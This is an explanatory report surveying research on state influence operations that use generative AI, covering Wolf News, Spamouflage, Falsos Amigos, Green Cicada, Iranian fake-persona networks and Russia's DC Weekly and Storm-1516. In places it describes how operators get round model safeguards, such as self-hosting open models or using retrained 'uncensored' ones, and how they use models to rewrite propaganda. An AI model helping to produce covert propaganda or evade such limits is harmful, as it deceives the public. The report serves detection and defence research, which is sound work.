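# State influence campaigns using generative AI: what independent researchers have found

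## Who studies these campaigns, and how can they tell that AI was used?

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. The message can be true or false, as Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). In one of their examples, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake social media accounts, used Facebook in 2016 to organise both protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Such work used to require people who could write passable American English all day. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, can now write the English and create a face for its supposed author. Since 2023 researchers have documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations that use generative AI.

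How an operator accesses a model determines who can stop them. Closed models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay on their developer's servers, and customers can use them only through the developer's service. The developer can write terms of use that forbid covert propaganda, train the model to refuse certain requests, ban accounts whose logs show abuse, and block whole countries. An open-weight model ("open model" for short) is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download and run. Running a model on one's own or rented machines is called self-hosting. An open model may come with terms of use, but when it is self-hosted, the developer has no logs to check for violations and no accounts to ban. The model keeps its trained refusals until someone retrains it to remove them. An uncensored model is an open model that third parties have altered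 in this way, so that it seldom refuses.

### The researchers and their funders

Five groups produce most of the published work from outside the AI companies and social media platforms. They are independent of those companies, but they may still have clients or patrons.

Two of them sell intelligence. Graphika studies online networks for companies and public bodies. Its *Falsos Amigos*, an investigation of a network of fake news sites, lists technology among the industries the company serves, so Graphika is not fully independent of the platforms either. Recorded Future sells warnings about cyberattacks and other threats. It had more than 1,900 clients in September 2024, including the governments of 45 countries, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advised Mastercard on buying it. Mastercard completed the purchase that December (Mastercard, 2024).

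The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is part of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, and often works with governments. DFRLab (2025) reports that it advised the G7 states and ran a training academy with Canada's foreign ministry. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub grew out of a 2017 partnership between Darren Linvill, who studies communication, and the economist Patrick Warren, who together uncovered more than 3 million tweets by Russian trolls. In 2022, the Knight Foundation gave the Hub $3.8 million, which the university matched, to fund four years of work.

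Craig Newmark Philanthropies (2019) started the Stanford Internet Observatory with a $5 million gift. Platforms used to give the Observatory data on the accounts they had removed, access that outsiders now mostly lack. Its former research director, Renée DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, counts more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In one of them, the Observatory and DFRLab examined six networks that Twitter had connected to China and Iran before the 2022 US midterm elections. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 got no likes.

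Accounts differ on what happened to the Observatory in 2024. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that June that its founding director had left, that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, and that the lab would do no more research on elections. Conservative groups had sued the lab and its researchers three times, and a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives had subpoenaed its documents. Stanford denied the story. The Stanford Internet Observatory said in a statement that outside pressure had not shut it down and that it would continue its work on child safety and other online harms, but admitted that its founding grants would soon run out. In September 2025 a Tech Impact and Policy Center replaced the Observatory's parent body, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, whose archived home page does not list the Observatory among its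 programmes. Stanford may never have formally closed the Observatory, but its reports on state campaigns ended in 2024.

One of the lawsuits outlived it, but a district court dismissed the case in July 2026 (Techdirt, *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, 2026), and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 24. The court found that the plaintiff had not shown that Stanford caused her injury, according to the opinion quoted at length in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026). DiResta was a defendant and so is not a neutral source, but the quotations are the court's own words.

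### The forecast of January 2023

Before it shrank, the Observatory helped write a forecast that can now be compared with actual campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues, who came from the Observatory, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and OpenAI, drew on a workshop of 30 experts held in October 2021. OpenAI had a stake in the subject because it sells access to closed models, and they acknowledge a possible bias. They also described a free, easy-to-use, state-of-the-art text generator as a future possibility, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before the paper was published.

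The paper sorts its predictions using researcher Camille François's framework, which separates the actors behind an operation, their behaviour, and the content they spread. On actors, Goldstein and colleagues expected the lower cost of generating text to draw in more propagandists and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. On behaviour, they expected larger campaigns, cheaper testing of messages across platforms, and new tactics such as chatbots that argue with targets one to one. They thought the content would become more persuasive where the propagandist knows the audience's language or culture poorly, and harder to discover because a model can word the same message differently every time.

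Part of the case was a cost comparison. Suppose a propagandist pays an hourly wage *w*, and a worker can either write *h* posts or review *r* posts in an hour. Writing *n* posts by hand then costs *nw/h*. If only a share *p* of a model's output is usable, getting *n* usable posts means generating and reviewing *n/p* posts, which costs (*n/p*) × (*c* + *w/r*), where *c* is the cost of generating one post. With a model that somebody else has already trained, *c* is close to zero, so AI is cheaper whenever *r/h* is greater than 1/*p*. If one post in five is usable, for example, AI is cheaper as long as the worker can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This seems hard to dispute, but it covers only the cost of writing, and the cost of getting people to look at the posts stays the same.

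Goldstein and colleagues then went through possible defences, arranged by what a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread the output, and an audience that believes it. The ideas ran from export controls on chips to proof that a real person is behind each account to media literacy campaigns. On access they weighed five limits that a developer could impose:

- making customers declare their purpose and cutting off those who stray from it
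- forbidding apps that let strangers type freely into the model
- serving only trusted institutions
- capping or reviewing unusually heavy use
- screening what users type

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in developers' limits on who can use their models. A strict developer loses customers to a lax one, and propagandists can switch too. Marketing firms that run covert campaigns on the side also have legitimate reasons to hold an account. Most importantly, limits on closed models work only while open models are clearly worse. In September 2022 the largest closed models had two to three times as many parameters as the largest open one, and the researchers thought such a gap could still cost propagandists money. They did not expect any reasonable set of defences to keep language models out of influence operations entirely.

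### Traces of AI use

AI was predicted to make propaganda harder to discover. Researchers used to catch many operations by their language, such as one sentence pasted across hundreds of accounts, a misused idiom, or a backtick where an English speaker would type an apostrophe. A language model removes most of these clues, so investigators now look for traces left by the model itself.

The best of these signs is a prompt leak, which is text that an operator publishes by mistake and that reveals the model or the operator's instructions to it, such as a chatbot's refusal left in a news article. A leak proves that AI was used to produce that piece of text, and sometimes reveals what the operator wanted from it.

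A tool's name in a web page's code is nearly as good evidence of AI use. On four of the sites in *Falsos Amigos*, Graphika found references to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, along with parts of the prompts, one of which mentioned "children aged 8-16". This is strong evidence that the sites' logos were made with DALL-E, but it doesn't show whether AI was used to write their articles. A visible watermark can also identify the tool. Fake Facebook accounts that promoted a pro-Kremlin party in Moldova used portraits with DALL-E 2's watermark still in the corner.

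Reverse image search looks for other copies of a picture online. It works when the operator has used a stock avatar, a ready-made digital presenter that a video company offers to all its customers, because the same face may also appear in unrelated marketing videos. The faces of the newsreaders on Wolf News, an invented outlet in pro-Chinese videos, did.

AI-generated faces have no matching original to find, so investigators have to look for flaws in the image. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, published in May 2025, traces how the technology behind fake profile pictures changed. Older pictures came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes faces and another compares them with real photographs until the fakes pass as real. From 2019, a website called ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com showed a new GAN face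 each time a visitor refreshed the page. Visitors had no control over the result, and investigators soon learned to spot the common flaws: lopsided glasses and earrings, collars that dissolve into odd shapes, backgrounds that make no sense, and teeth and eyes at a different angle from the head.

Diffusion models, the technique behind tools such as Midjourney, start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written description. The user can ask for a particular face in front of the Eiffel Tower, then ask for different glasses. Because of this flexibility, most of the old clues no longer work. DFRLab lists newer ones, including malformed hands, misspelled lettering (one picture got "Trump" wrong), woven patterns that become irregular, and skin and lighting that look too perfect. Such lists become outdated as the tools improve, and DFRLab noted at the time that ChatGPT-4o was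 already getting lettering right.

Comparing accounts with one another will probably remain useful for longer than inspecting single pictures. In a network of more than 100 accounts with likely ties to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, DFRLab found the same invented men on several profiles with small variations. Midjourney offers such variations and produces pictures in sets of four, so DFRLab judged it the likely tool and reasoned that a character seen on only two or three accounts might also appear on one not yet found. Another network praised the head of the 2023 UN climate summit in the United Arab Emirates, and many of its portraits showed women in front of landmarks. DFRLab gave several image generators the same template, a woman of some nationality in front of a monument, and got pictures with a similar theme. This is consistent with the operators having used a template, but it is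 far from proof.

Writing style is the weakest sign of AI use. Graphika's evidence about the articles in *Falsos Amigos* included flowery phrases, many emojis, and openings such as "In today's fast-paced world". Human copywriters also write this way, and an operator who wants plainer prose can ask the model for it. In experiments cited by Goldstein and colleagues, people were only slightly better than chance at telling news articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, from real ones.

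### From a trace to a culprit

Detecting AI text, identifying the model and attributing the operation to a state are separate judgements because they rest on different evidence. Graphika concluded that the *Falsos Amigos* network had almost certainly used AI to translate and summarise articles, but did not name the model. It also concluded that DALL-E had very likely made some of the images and that the operators were very likely in China, but it declined to attribute the network to any specific actor.

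Outside researchers often get stuck at that last step. Platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns and the devices behind an account. As DiResta explains, such signals could convince Twitter that a network was operating from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. Outside researchers see none of those signals, but they can follow an operation from one platform to the next. The developer of a closed model can see the prompts. It took several groups to trace the STOIC campaign. DFRLab and other researchers analysed it, Meta and OpenAI attributed it to the firm, and journalists and an Israeli research group then revealed that an Israeli ministry had paid for it.

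Graphika attaches numbers to its verbal judgements of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Real chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

When Graphika has too little information to estimate a likelihood, it may write that the evidence "suggests" something. It rates its confidence separately, from low to high, based on the quality of the sources and how far it could corroborate them. The likelihood percentages are analysts' judgements, not measured success rates, but they help a reader see how doubt accumulates. If it is 80% probable that an operation used AI and 80% probable that its operators are in China, and the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 64%.

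Scales of this kind do not correct for the fact that researchers see only some operations. Goldstein and colleagues warned that published takedowns probably undercount the total, since operators try to stay hidden. AI makes this bias worse, because prompts leak only when operators publish text without reading it. An operator who proofreads, renames image files and asks for plain prose leaves weak traces or none. The documented cases therefore overrepresent careless operators, and researchers cannot use them to estimate what share of all operations use AI or how well the competent ones do. The cases may also misrepresent which models operators choose, because leaked refusals come only from models that refuse requests.

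## What have researchers found in Chinese and Iranian campaigns?

### Wolf News

Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge, is a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts that Graphika has tracked since 2019. It usually made short videos from stock pictures and news clips, with a robotic English voice-over. In late 2022 it began promoting two videos that also had newsreaders, a man and a woman presenting for an outlet called Wolf News. One video accused the US government of meeting gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". The other stressed that the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate.

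Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, describes the first state-aligned operation Graphika had seen using video of people who do not exist. Graphika's analysts initially took the newsreaders for paid actors, a reasonable guess because an unrelated operation in Pakistan had hired people to read scripts for fake news reports. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. The man called himself Alex on Wolf News, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023). In an advertisement for freight brokers, he was "Mr. Cruise" and told viewers that he was an avatar. Both faces were stock avatars from Synthesia, a British company, which listed them on its website as "Anna" and "Jason".

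Synthesia's rules should have prevented this. Its website said that political content "is not tolerated or approved" and that the company screened every video before releasing it to "trusted clients". Subscriptions started at $30 a month. According to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*, the company did not answer questions about Graphika's findings, though it had recently confirmed that someone had used its technology for pro-military propaganda in Burkina Faso.

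Neither video got more than 300 views. Graphika thought the operators had mainly gained speed and low cost, much as Goldstein and colleagues had forecast a month earlier. The scripts were still full of grammatical errors and the operators still relied on fake accounts to spread the videos, so the avatars had not made the propaganda any good. Because the operators had bought a commercial product instead of building their own, Graphika expected others to use whatever tools were easiest to get. That makes moderating those tools important. Graphika also expected more convincing fakes as operators learned to combine techniques, for example by having a language model write the avatar's script.

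Wolf News became much better known than one would expect from its view counts. In September 2025, The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* still used it as an example of what American users might have seen "in recent months".

### Chinese campaigns after Wolf News

One Chinese campaign got many views. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, used the name Shadow Play for a group of YouTube channels that had published more than 4,500 videos with AI-generated voices, praising China's technology and infrastructure, among other things. The channels had gained 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers since mid-2022, according to Sumability's *Researchers Expose Coordinated Chinese Propaganda Campaign Using AI to Influence YouTube Audiences*, a summary of ASPI's findings. That is an average of about 27,000 views per video, roughly ninety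 times the maximum for Wolf News. ASPI thought that the Chinese state probably directed the campaign through a contractor or a "patriotic" company. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the number of views. A synthetic voice saves the cost of a narrator, but it doesn't explain why people would watch, and some of the views may have been bought, which can't be determined from a view count alone.

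Spamouflage began using AI personas in 2024 to make its accounts more convincing. Graphika's *The Americans* describes accounts that posed as US voters, a small part of the network but more carefully built than its usual profiles. By March 2026 its English had improved too. Graphika (2026) kept a running log of online activity around the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. It identified 26 likely Spamouflage accounts on X that were criticising the Trump administration, in activity that started ten days after the war began. The replies under their posts were probably AI-generated and read like casual American English, with "pls", "OMG" and missing punctuation. These replies came from 23 other accounts that Graphika also tied, with varying certainty, to Spamouflage, so the exchanges were mostly within the network.

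Pro-Beijing networks still typically produce a lot of content without attracting an audience. A spokesperson for Google's Threat Intelligence Group told BusinessWorld that Dragonbridge was the most prolific pro-Beijing operator it was tracking in early 2026. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) described a network with six clusters of accounts. The largest had 151 accounts aimed at Americans, and those that blamed Trump for worsening the fentanyl crisis had virtually no followers.

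The *Falsos Amigos* network, which Graphika exposed in August 2025, used AI to repackage existing propaganda. Its 11 web domains and 16 social media accounts republished English articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, as the work of independent news sites. English readers got summaries, while French, Spanish and Vietnamese readers mostly got translations. The copies appeared at the same time as the originals. Some closed with phrases such as "For young news enthusiasts and global explorers alike", which look like descriptions of the target audience that the model included in the text. Any attempt to hide the source was careless, because each article ended with a box linking to the CGTN original.

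The active Facebook pages had between 3,000 and 6,000 followers each, but most posts got almost no likes, shares or comments. One page, Actu Méridien, received up to 2,000 likes per post in its first weeks but only one per post in late April 2025, which suggests that somebody had paid for the earlier likes. At least three pages also bought ads. The name on one of the ads matched the LinkedIn profile of a CGTN employee, and the security certificate of one domain listed a company that CGTN and its sister broadcaster had set up. Graphika could not confirm that the advertiser and the employee were the same person, which helps explain why it did not name an operator.

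According to Graphika's *Glass Onion*, China-based actors have used private firms since 2022 to set up fake news sites that launder pro-China messages, and Spamouflage has amplified some of those sites.

### Green Cicada and GoLaxy

*Green Cicada Network* (2024), a report by the Australian security firm CyberCX, identified at least 5,000 X accounts that a single AI system almost certainly controlled. The system reworded divisive posts by real users, mostly about American politics, as new posts and replies. Most of the accounts were dormant, and garbled output suggested that the operators were still experimenting. CyberCX thought the operators were probably using a Chinese-language model, and found links to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI. It also thought it possible that one person had developed the system and was running it on high-end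 consumer hardware.

The 2024 network, or a closely related one, came back. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) judged it very likely that a set of AI-assisted accounts posing as Australians, Americans and Filipinos originated in China. The Australian news site Crikey reported the details. The 130 accounts used phrasing, word counts and hashtags similar to those of the 2024 network. The 27 accounts posing as Australians had been stolen from real people. They posted about community events and outdoor activities, and occasionally said China was better than Australia at cooking or fitness. In November 2025, accounts from all three groups suddenly began posting about corruption allegations against the president of the Philippines. One account posing as an American recommended a local farmers' market with a picture that carried the watermark of China's state broadcaster.

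The accounts also leaked prompts. One posted a request that began "Please provide me with the news event", evidently a model's answer to an incomplete instruction. In the 2024 network, some accounts had posted that as an AI language model they must "follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government". Crikey took this to be part of the operators' instructions, and evidence that they had told the model to promote China. But it could just as well be a Chinese chatbot's stock refusal, which would be some evidence of where the model was made but very little evidence of who was using it.

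Ella Murray of Clemson told Crikey that the accounts were intervening in Western conversations "at a frightening scale". This seems overstated for 130 accounts that got little engagement. Fergus Ryan, writing in ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), praised the research but called the operation small next to the more than 10,000 China-linked YouTube channels that Google had removed in a single quarter. X suspended the network after Crikey asked about it. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor that studied data from 2024 to 2026, reported that pro-China and pro-Russia accounts across X were using AI for pictures and translation and behaving more like people, instead of flooding the platform with text. Its sample consists of accounts that a machine learning model flagged as suspicious, so the finding depends on how accurate that model is.

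Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe the most ambitious Chinese system known to outsiders. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) presented its researchers' work on the papers as evidence of a government-linked campaign of "unprecedented scale and precision". According to the researchers, GoLaxy said it could mine social media for psychological profiles of individuals, write messages to suit each of them, and have AI personas keep up the conversation. The papers also included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or a profiling tool. Companies exaggerate what their products can do, and Graphika believes nobody has convincingly observed a campaign of this kind. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a US congressional commission that he thought the Chinese military was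 capable of adopting generative AI for influence operations, but that he had no direct evidence it was doing so.

### Iran's fake Scots and Texans

One of Iran's most successful known campaigns hardly used AI. In *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, Linvill and Warren (2024) documented more than 80 X accounts that posed as British people, mostly young women. Nearly all the profile pictures were stolen from real people, and only a handful looked AI-generated. The accounts supported Scottish independence, attacked Conservative politicians and, from October 2023, denounced Israel's war in Gaza. They had written about 250,000 posts since late 2021 and gained over a million reposts, 3.2 million likes and nearly 250,000 followers. In early 2024 they wrote at least 4% of X posts about Scottish independence, four to five times the share of the Scottish National Party's official account.

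Most of the posts got little engagement, but a few went viral and one got more than a million views. Linvill and Warren therefore argue that the median is the wrong measure for an influence operation. Their argument also matters for judging the Chinese campaigns, although researchers have reported no comparable hits for Wolf News or *Falsos Amigos*. Posts about local politics got much more engagement than posts about Iran's own cause. In some weeks the posts about Gaza got virtually none, however many the network published.

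Linvill and Warren attributed the campaign to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), partly because of evidence of narrative laundering, or passing a false story through several outlets to hide its origin. In the story, American whistleblowers at a naval base in Crete revealed US help for Israeli attacks. It first appeared on a website that shared an IP address with sites Microsoft had linked to Iran. The fake Britons then promoted it with their own hashtags, and IUVM Press, an outlet the US Justice Department had tied to the IRGC, published the full text. The network and an IUVM site also both used the odd phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood".

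*From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) disclosed a smaller network of at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), the accounts posed as progressive Latina women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, Scottish and English supporters of Scottish independence, and Irish supporters of reunification, some of them converts to Islam. The X accounts produced 59,403 original posts. Within 24 hours of the first strikes on Iran in February 2026, accounts in the network began posting Iranian war propaganda, and after Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's death some praised him as a martyr. Murray and Linvill concluded that Iran was trying to shorten the war by using every account it had, including ones poorly placed to reach Americans or Israelis. Murray explained in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster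 and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) that the network was easy to identify because its accounts shared the same footage and hashtags.

Very little of this depended on AI-generated text. The Clemson report found "no sign of being written by a large language model". That alone would be weak evidence, but there were also signs of people typing. One "British" account copied a post and left a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag, as happens when someone switches between two keyboards. The accounts did use some AI-generated profile pictures and a few AI-generated war images, including one of a destroyed American base. Linvill told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns create their accounts "by hand" and work them into specific communities over time (Tuquero, 2026).

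The newer accounts may not have had time for that. Clemson said they had potentially reached millions of users, but potential reach tends to overstate the actual audience. Meta told Fox News (*Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*) that a third of the accounts listed on its platform had not been active during the war, and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers combined.

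An Iranian group had already used AI in December 2023, when it hijacked streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United Kingdom and broadcast a bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. In 2024 another Iranian operation used AI to rewrite genuine news for some of its four fake American news sites, but Linvill and Warren noted that few people had seen or shared the sites Microsoft named. DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024) measured how far Iran had come in a decade by a different operation from that year, the theft and attempted leak of documents from the Trump campaign.

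### AI pictures of the 2026 war

AI-generated pictures and videos circulated widely during the war with Iran, but many came from people who were open about which side they supported. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, and the state-controlled Tehran Times published one of a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Europol, the EU's police agency, said that IRGC accounts had used AI videos to glorify the organisation. Chinese state media also made AI content, including a video from the news agency Xinhua that mocked one of Trump's initiatives. All of this is propaganda, and some of it is fake, but this report does not count an embassy's posts under its own name as an influence operation.

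Graphika also logged AI material from pro-regime accounts with no established tie to the state. After American forces rescued two pilots in April, such accounts claimed that Iran had shot down more US aircraft during the mission, and posted likely AI-generated images of this. An Instagram user shared a deepfake of Trump to support the claim that he was "begging" other countries for help in the Strait of Hormuz. In May, an X user called Mahdi Hemmat posted a Lego-style AI video mocking Trump for suspending an operation to escort ships through the strait. Iranian embassies and the Fars news agency were also sharing cartoons and videos on this theme. It is unclear who makes the Lego-style videos, though Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien mention reports that Iranian teams produced the viral ones.

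Mahsa Alimardani of Witness, a human rights organisation, told Tuquero that the people who spread the regime's story with AI could be sincere sympathisers or paid to do it, and that it is hard to know which. Max Lesser of FDD had also seen accounts in India and Pakistan that seemed to post false war stories for advertising money. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of Bluesky by the think tank CSIS, selected accounts that behaved like earlier Iranian ones, but CSIS acknowledged that this did not prove an Iranian connection. A count of AI war videos is therefore a poor measure of what the Iranian state was doing. The fakes also hurt the cause they were meant to serve. The school strike was real, but Alimardani said that the fake backpack had helped people who denied it, and some dismissed a genuine photograph of the burial site as AI-generated.

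The clearest case of AI footage fooling the press came from an operation against Iran's government. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examines more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. On June 23, 2025, while Israel was still bombing Tehran's Evin Prison, one account posted an AI-generated video of the strike, which several international news outlets republished as real. Other accounts then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. Most of these posts got virtually no engagement, though one reached 46,000 views, and no crowd came. The researchers could not attribute the network conclusively. They thought an Israeli government agency or a closely supervised contractor most likely ran it, with an American agency less likely and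 any other government unlikely. They rely heavily on timing, because the video appeared so early that its makers probably knew about the strike in advance, but they accept that a professional team could conceivably have produced it without notice.

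## Has AI made Russian campaigns more productive, persuasive or widely seen?

The best evidence on how AI affects influence operations comes from DC Weekly, a Russian website whose operators started using AI on a known date. The site posed as an American news outlet, with a professional template, fake journalists and a constant supply of news, most of it taken from other outlets. This news provided cover for narrative laundering, which means spreading false stories in a way that hides their origin. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen such stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

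Clemson researchers downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,889 articles from that archive, dated April to November 2023, to compare the site before and after the switch.

### How DC Weekly used AI

Before September 20, 2023, the operators copied articles word for word and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Most of the articles came from the Russian state outlet RT and the Gateway Pundit, a highly partisan American site. From that date, they took stories mainly from Fox News and Russian state media and used a language model to rewrite them. Searches for phrases from the rewritten articles found no matches, but the facts, quotations and pictures matched articles that the source sites had published the same day. One article from September 20 carried a notice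 that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Models' statements about which version they are are sometimes wrong, so the notice is stronger evidence that AI rewrote the article than that the model was GPT-3.

Other leaked notes show the political slant the operators wanted. One described an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine" and cynical about NATO and American politicians. According to another, the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

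The operators also had the model score source articles for importance. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency got 75, on the grounds that it could damage public trust and lead to investigations. A story about a threat to police officers also got 75, despite a note in the model's output that it might not have global implications. Wack and colleagues presume that the scores helped the operators decide what to publish. This is plausible, but researchers could see scores only when they leaked into published articles, so it is unclear which stories, if any, were rejected because of their scores.

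### More articles on different subjects

DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles per day after switching to AI as it had before. The site had slowed down a lot in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the switch, though a slump just beforehand can inflate such a result.

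The rise in output is a little surprising, because AI is usually expected to save the work of writing, and DC Weekly's operators had been copying and pasting, which takes almost no work. The gain probably came from having more material to use. The operators had relied on sources that already had the right slant, and those sources published a limited number of articles. With a model that could translate Russian and add cynicism on request, they could use almost anything from Fox News or Russian state media. The scoring may also have saved them the work of choosing articles. The study cannot rule out that something else, such as the budget or the staff, changed at the same time.

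To test whether the site's content became more varied, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together ("topics") and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They used 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each topic's share of the article. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article divides more evenly among more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they call it "almost twice" the earlier figure. The average also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

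This average measures how mixed each article was, not how many subjects the site covered. A site with one article on gardening, one on tax and one on war would score zero if each article kept to its subject. The wider choice of sources is more direct evidence of breadth. The site's subjects also changed between June and October, according to a second test in which a language model rated how well descriptions such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The war that began in Israel and Gaza that October explains only part of this, since the scores for guns and crime still rose when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this mix, or it may have been a side effect of the new sources.

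### Equally persuasive, if people read it

Wack and colleagues then tested whether the extra output had reduced quality. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to Americans, and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Each participant saw articles from only one period and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with the main claim and how credible the site seemed. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI versions, and credibility differed by about one hundredth of the scale (β = 0.012, P = 0.513). Neither difference was statistically significant.

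The comparison is a harder test of AI than it may seem, because the older articles came from professional writers at established outlets, not from Russian trolls with poor English. However, the survey tested a random selection of the site's war coverage, not the invented stories that the site existed to spread.

An earlier experiment did use propagandists' own writing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a team from Stanford and Georgetown, took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. Their claims included that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. For each topic, GPT-3 received a sentence or two with the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as models of style, and wrote three new versions. The researchers then surveyed 8,221 Americans:

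| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from prompts in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles, from prompts in better English | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was, because it covers only the articles that had done best with the respondents. Some of those probably did well by luck, and a propagandist would have to test articles on an audience to find them. The survey dates from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so writing quality is unlikely to be the main limit on an operation.

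In both experiments, people read the articles because a survey asked them to, so the results can't show whether anyone would otherwise have come across the articles or read past the headline. The DC Weekly study also covers only one site.

### Filler and fabrications

After the BBC's report, more fake American news sites appeared using DC Weekly's methods. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that spreads invented stories, now uses such sites on a much larger scale. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted more than 300 new sites between January and September 2025. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation under US sanctions, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The operators have very likely moved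 to AI models they host themselves since the DC Weekly period.

Most of the sites' content is filler, meaning real news that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. Filler makes a site look like a working news outlet before the campaign uses it, and AI has made it easy to produce in new languages. In July 2025, sites posing as a fact-checking organisation called Truefact began to appear, some of them in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

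The other kind is a targeted fabrication, which may use a forged document, an interview with a fake whistleblower or a deepfake. In March 2025, for example, one site used a forged letter to claim that Zelensky was paying journalists to attack Trump. Sympathetic influencers then spread such stories on social media.

Most of Storm-1516's sites never carry an original fabrication or appear on social media. Of the 35 sites aimed at Americans that the operators registered on January 29, 2025, only six had done either by the time Recorded Future published its report that September. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news, apparently without an audience. The number of sites is therefore a reasonable measure of how much filler Storm-1516 can produce, but a bad measure of its influence.

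Researchers disagree about whether Storm-1516 reaches people. In the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations that use AI, including Storm-1516, Spamouflage and *Falsos Amigos*. They concluded that AI had made operations faster and larger, but that the content was still poor and got little organic engagement (views, likes and shares from real people, not from an operation's own accounts or paid promotion). One pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, made a film against the International Olympic Committee with an imitation Tom Cruise. Another, Operation Undercut, made AI cartoons about Moldova's president during the 2025 election. The cartoons seem to have got no attention outside the operation's own network and a few accounts that regularly promote it. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy argue that researchers who had expected AI to bring more sophisticated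 campaigns largely overstated the danger.

Recorded Future, by contrast, believes that Storm-1516's targeted stories regularly get high organic engagement and sometimes enter mainstream politics, as the yacht story did.

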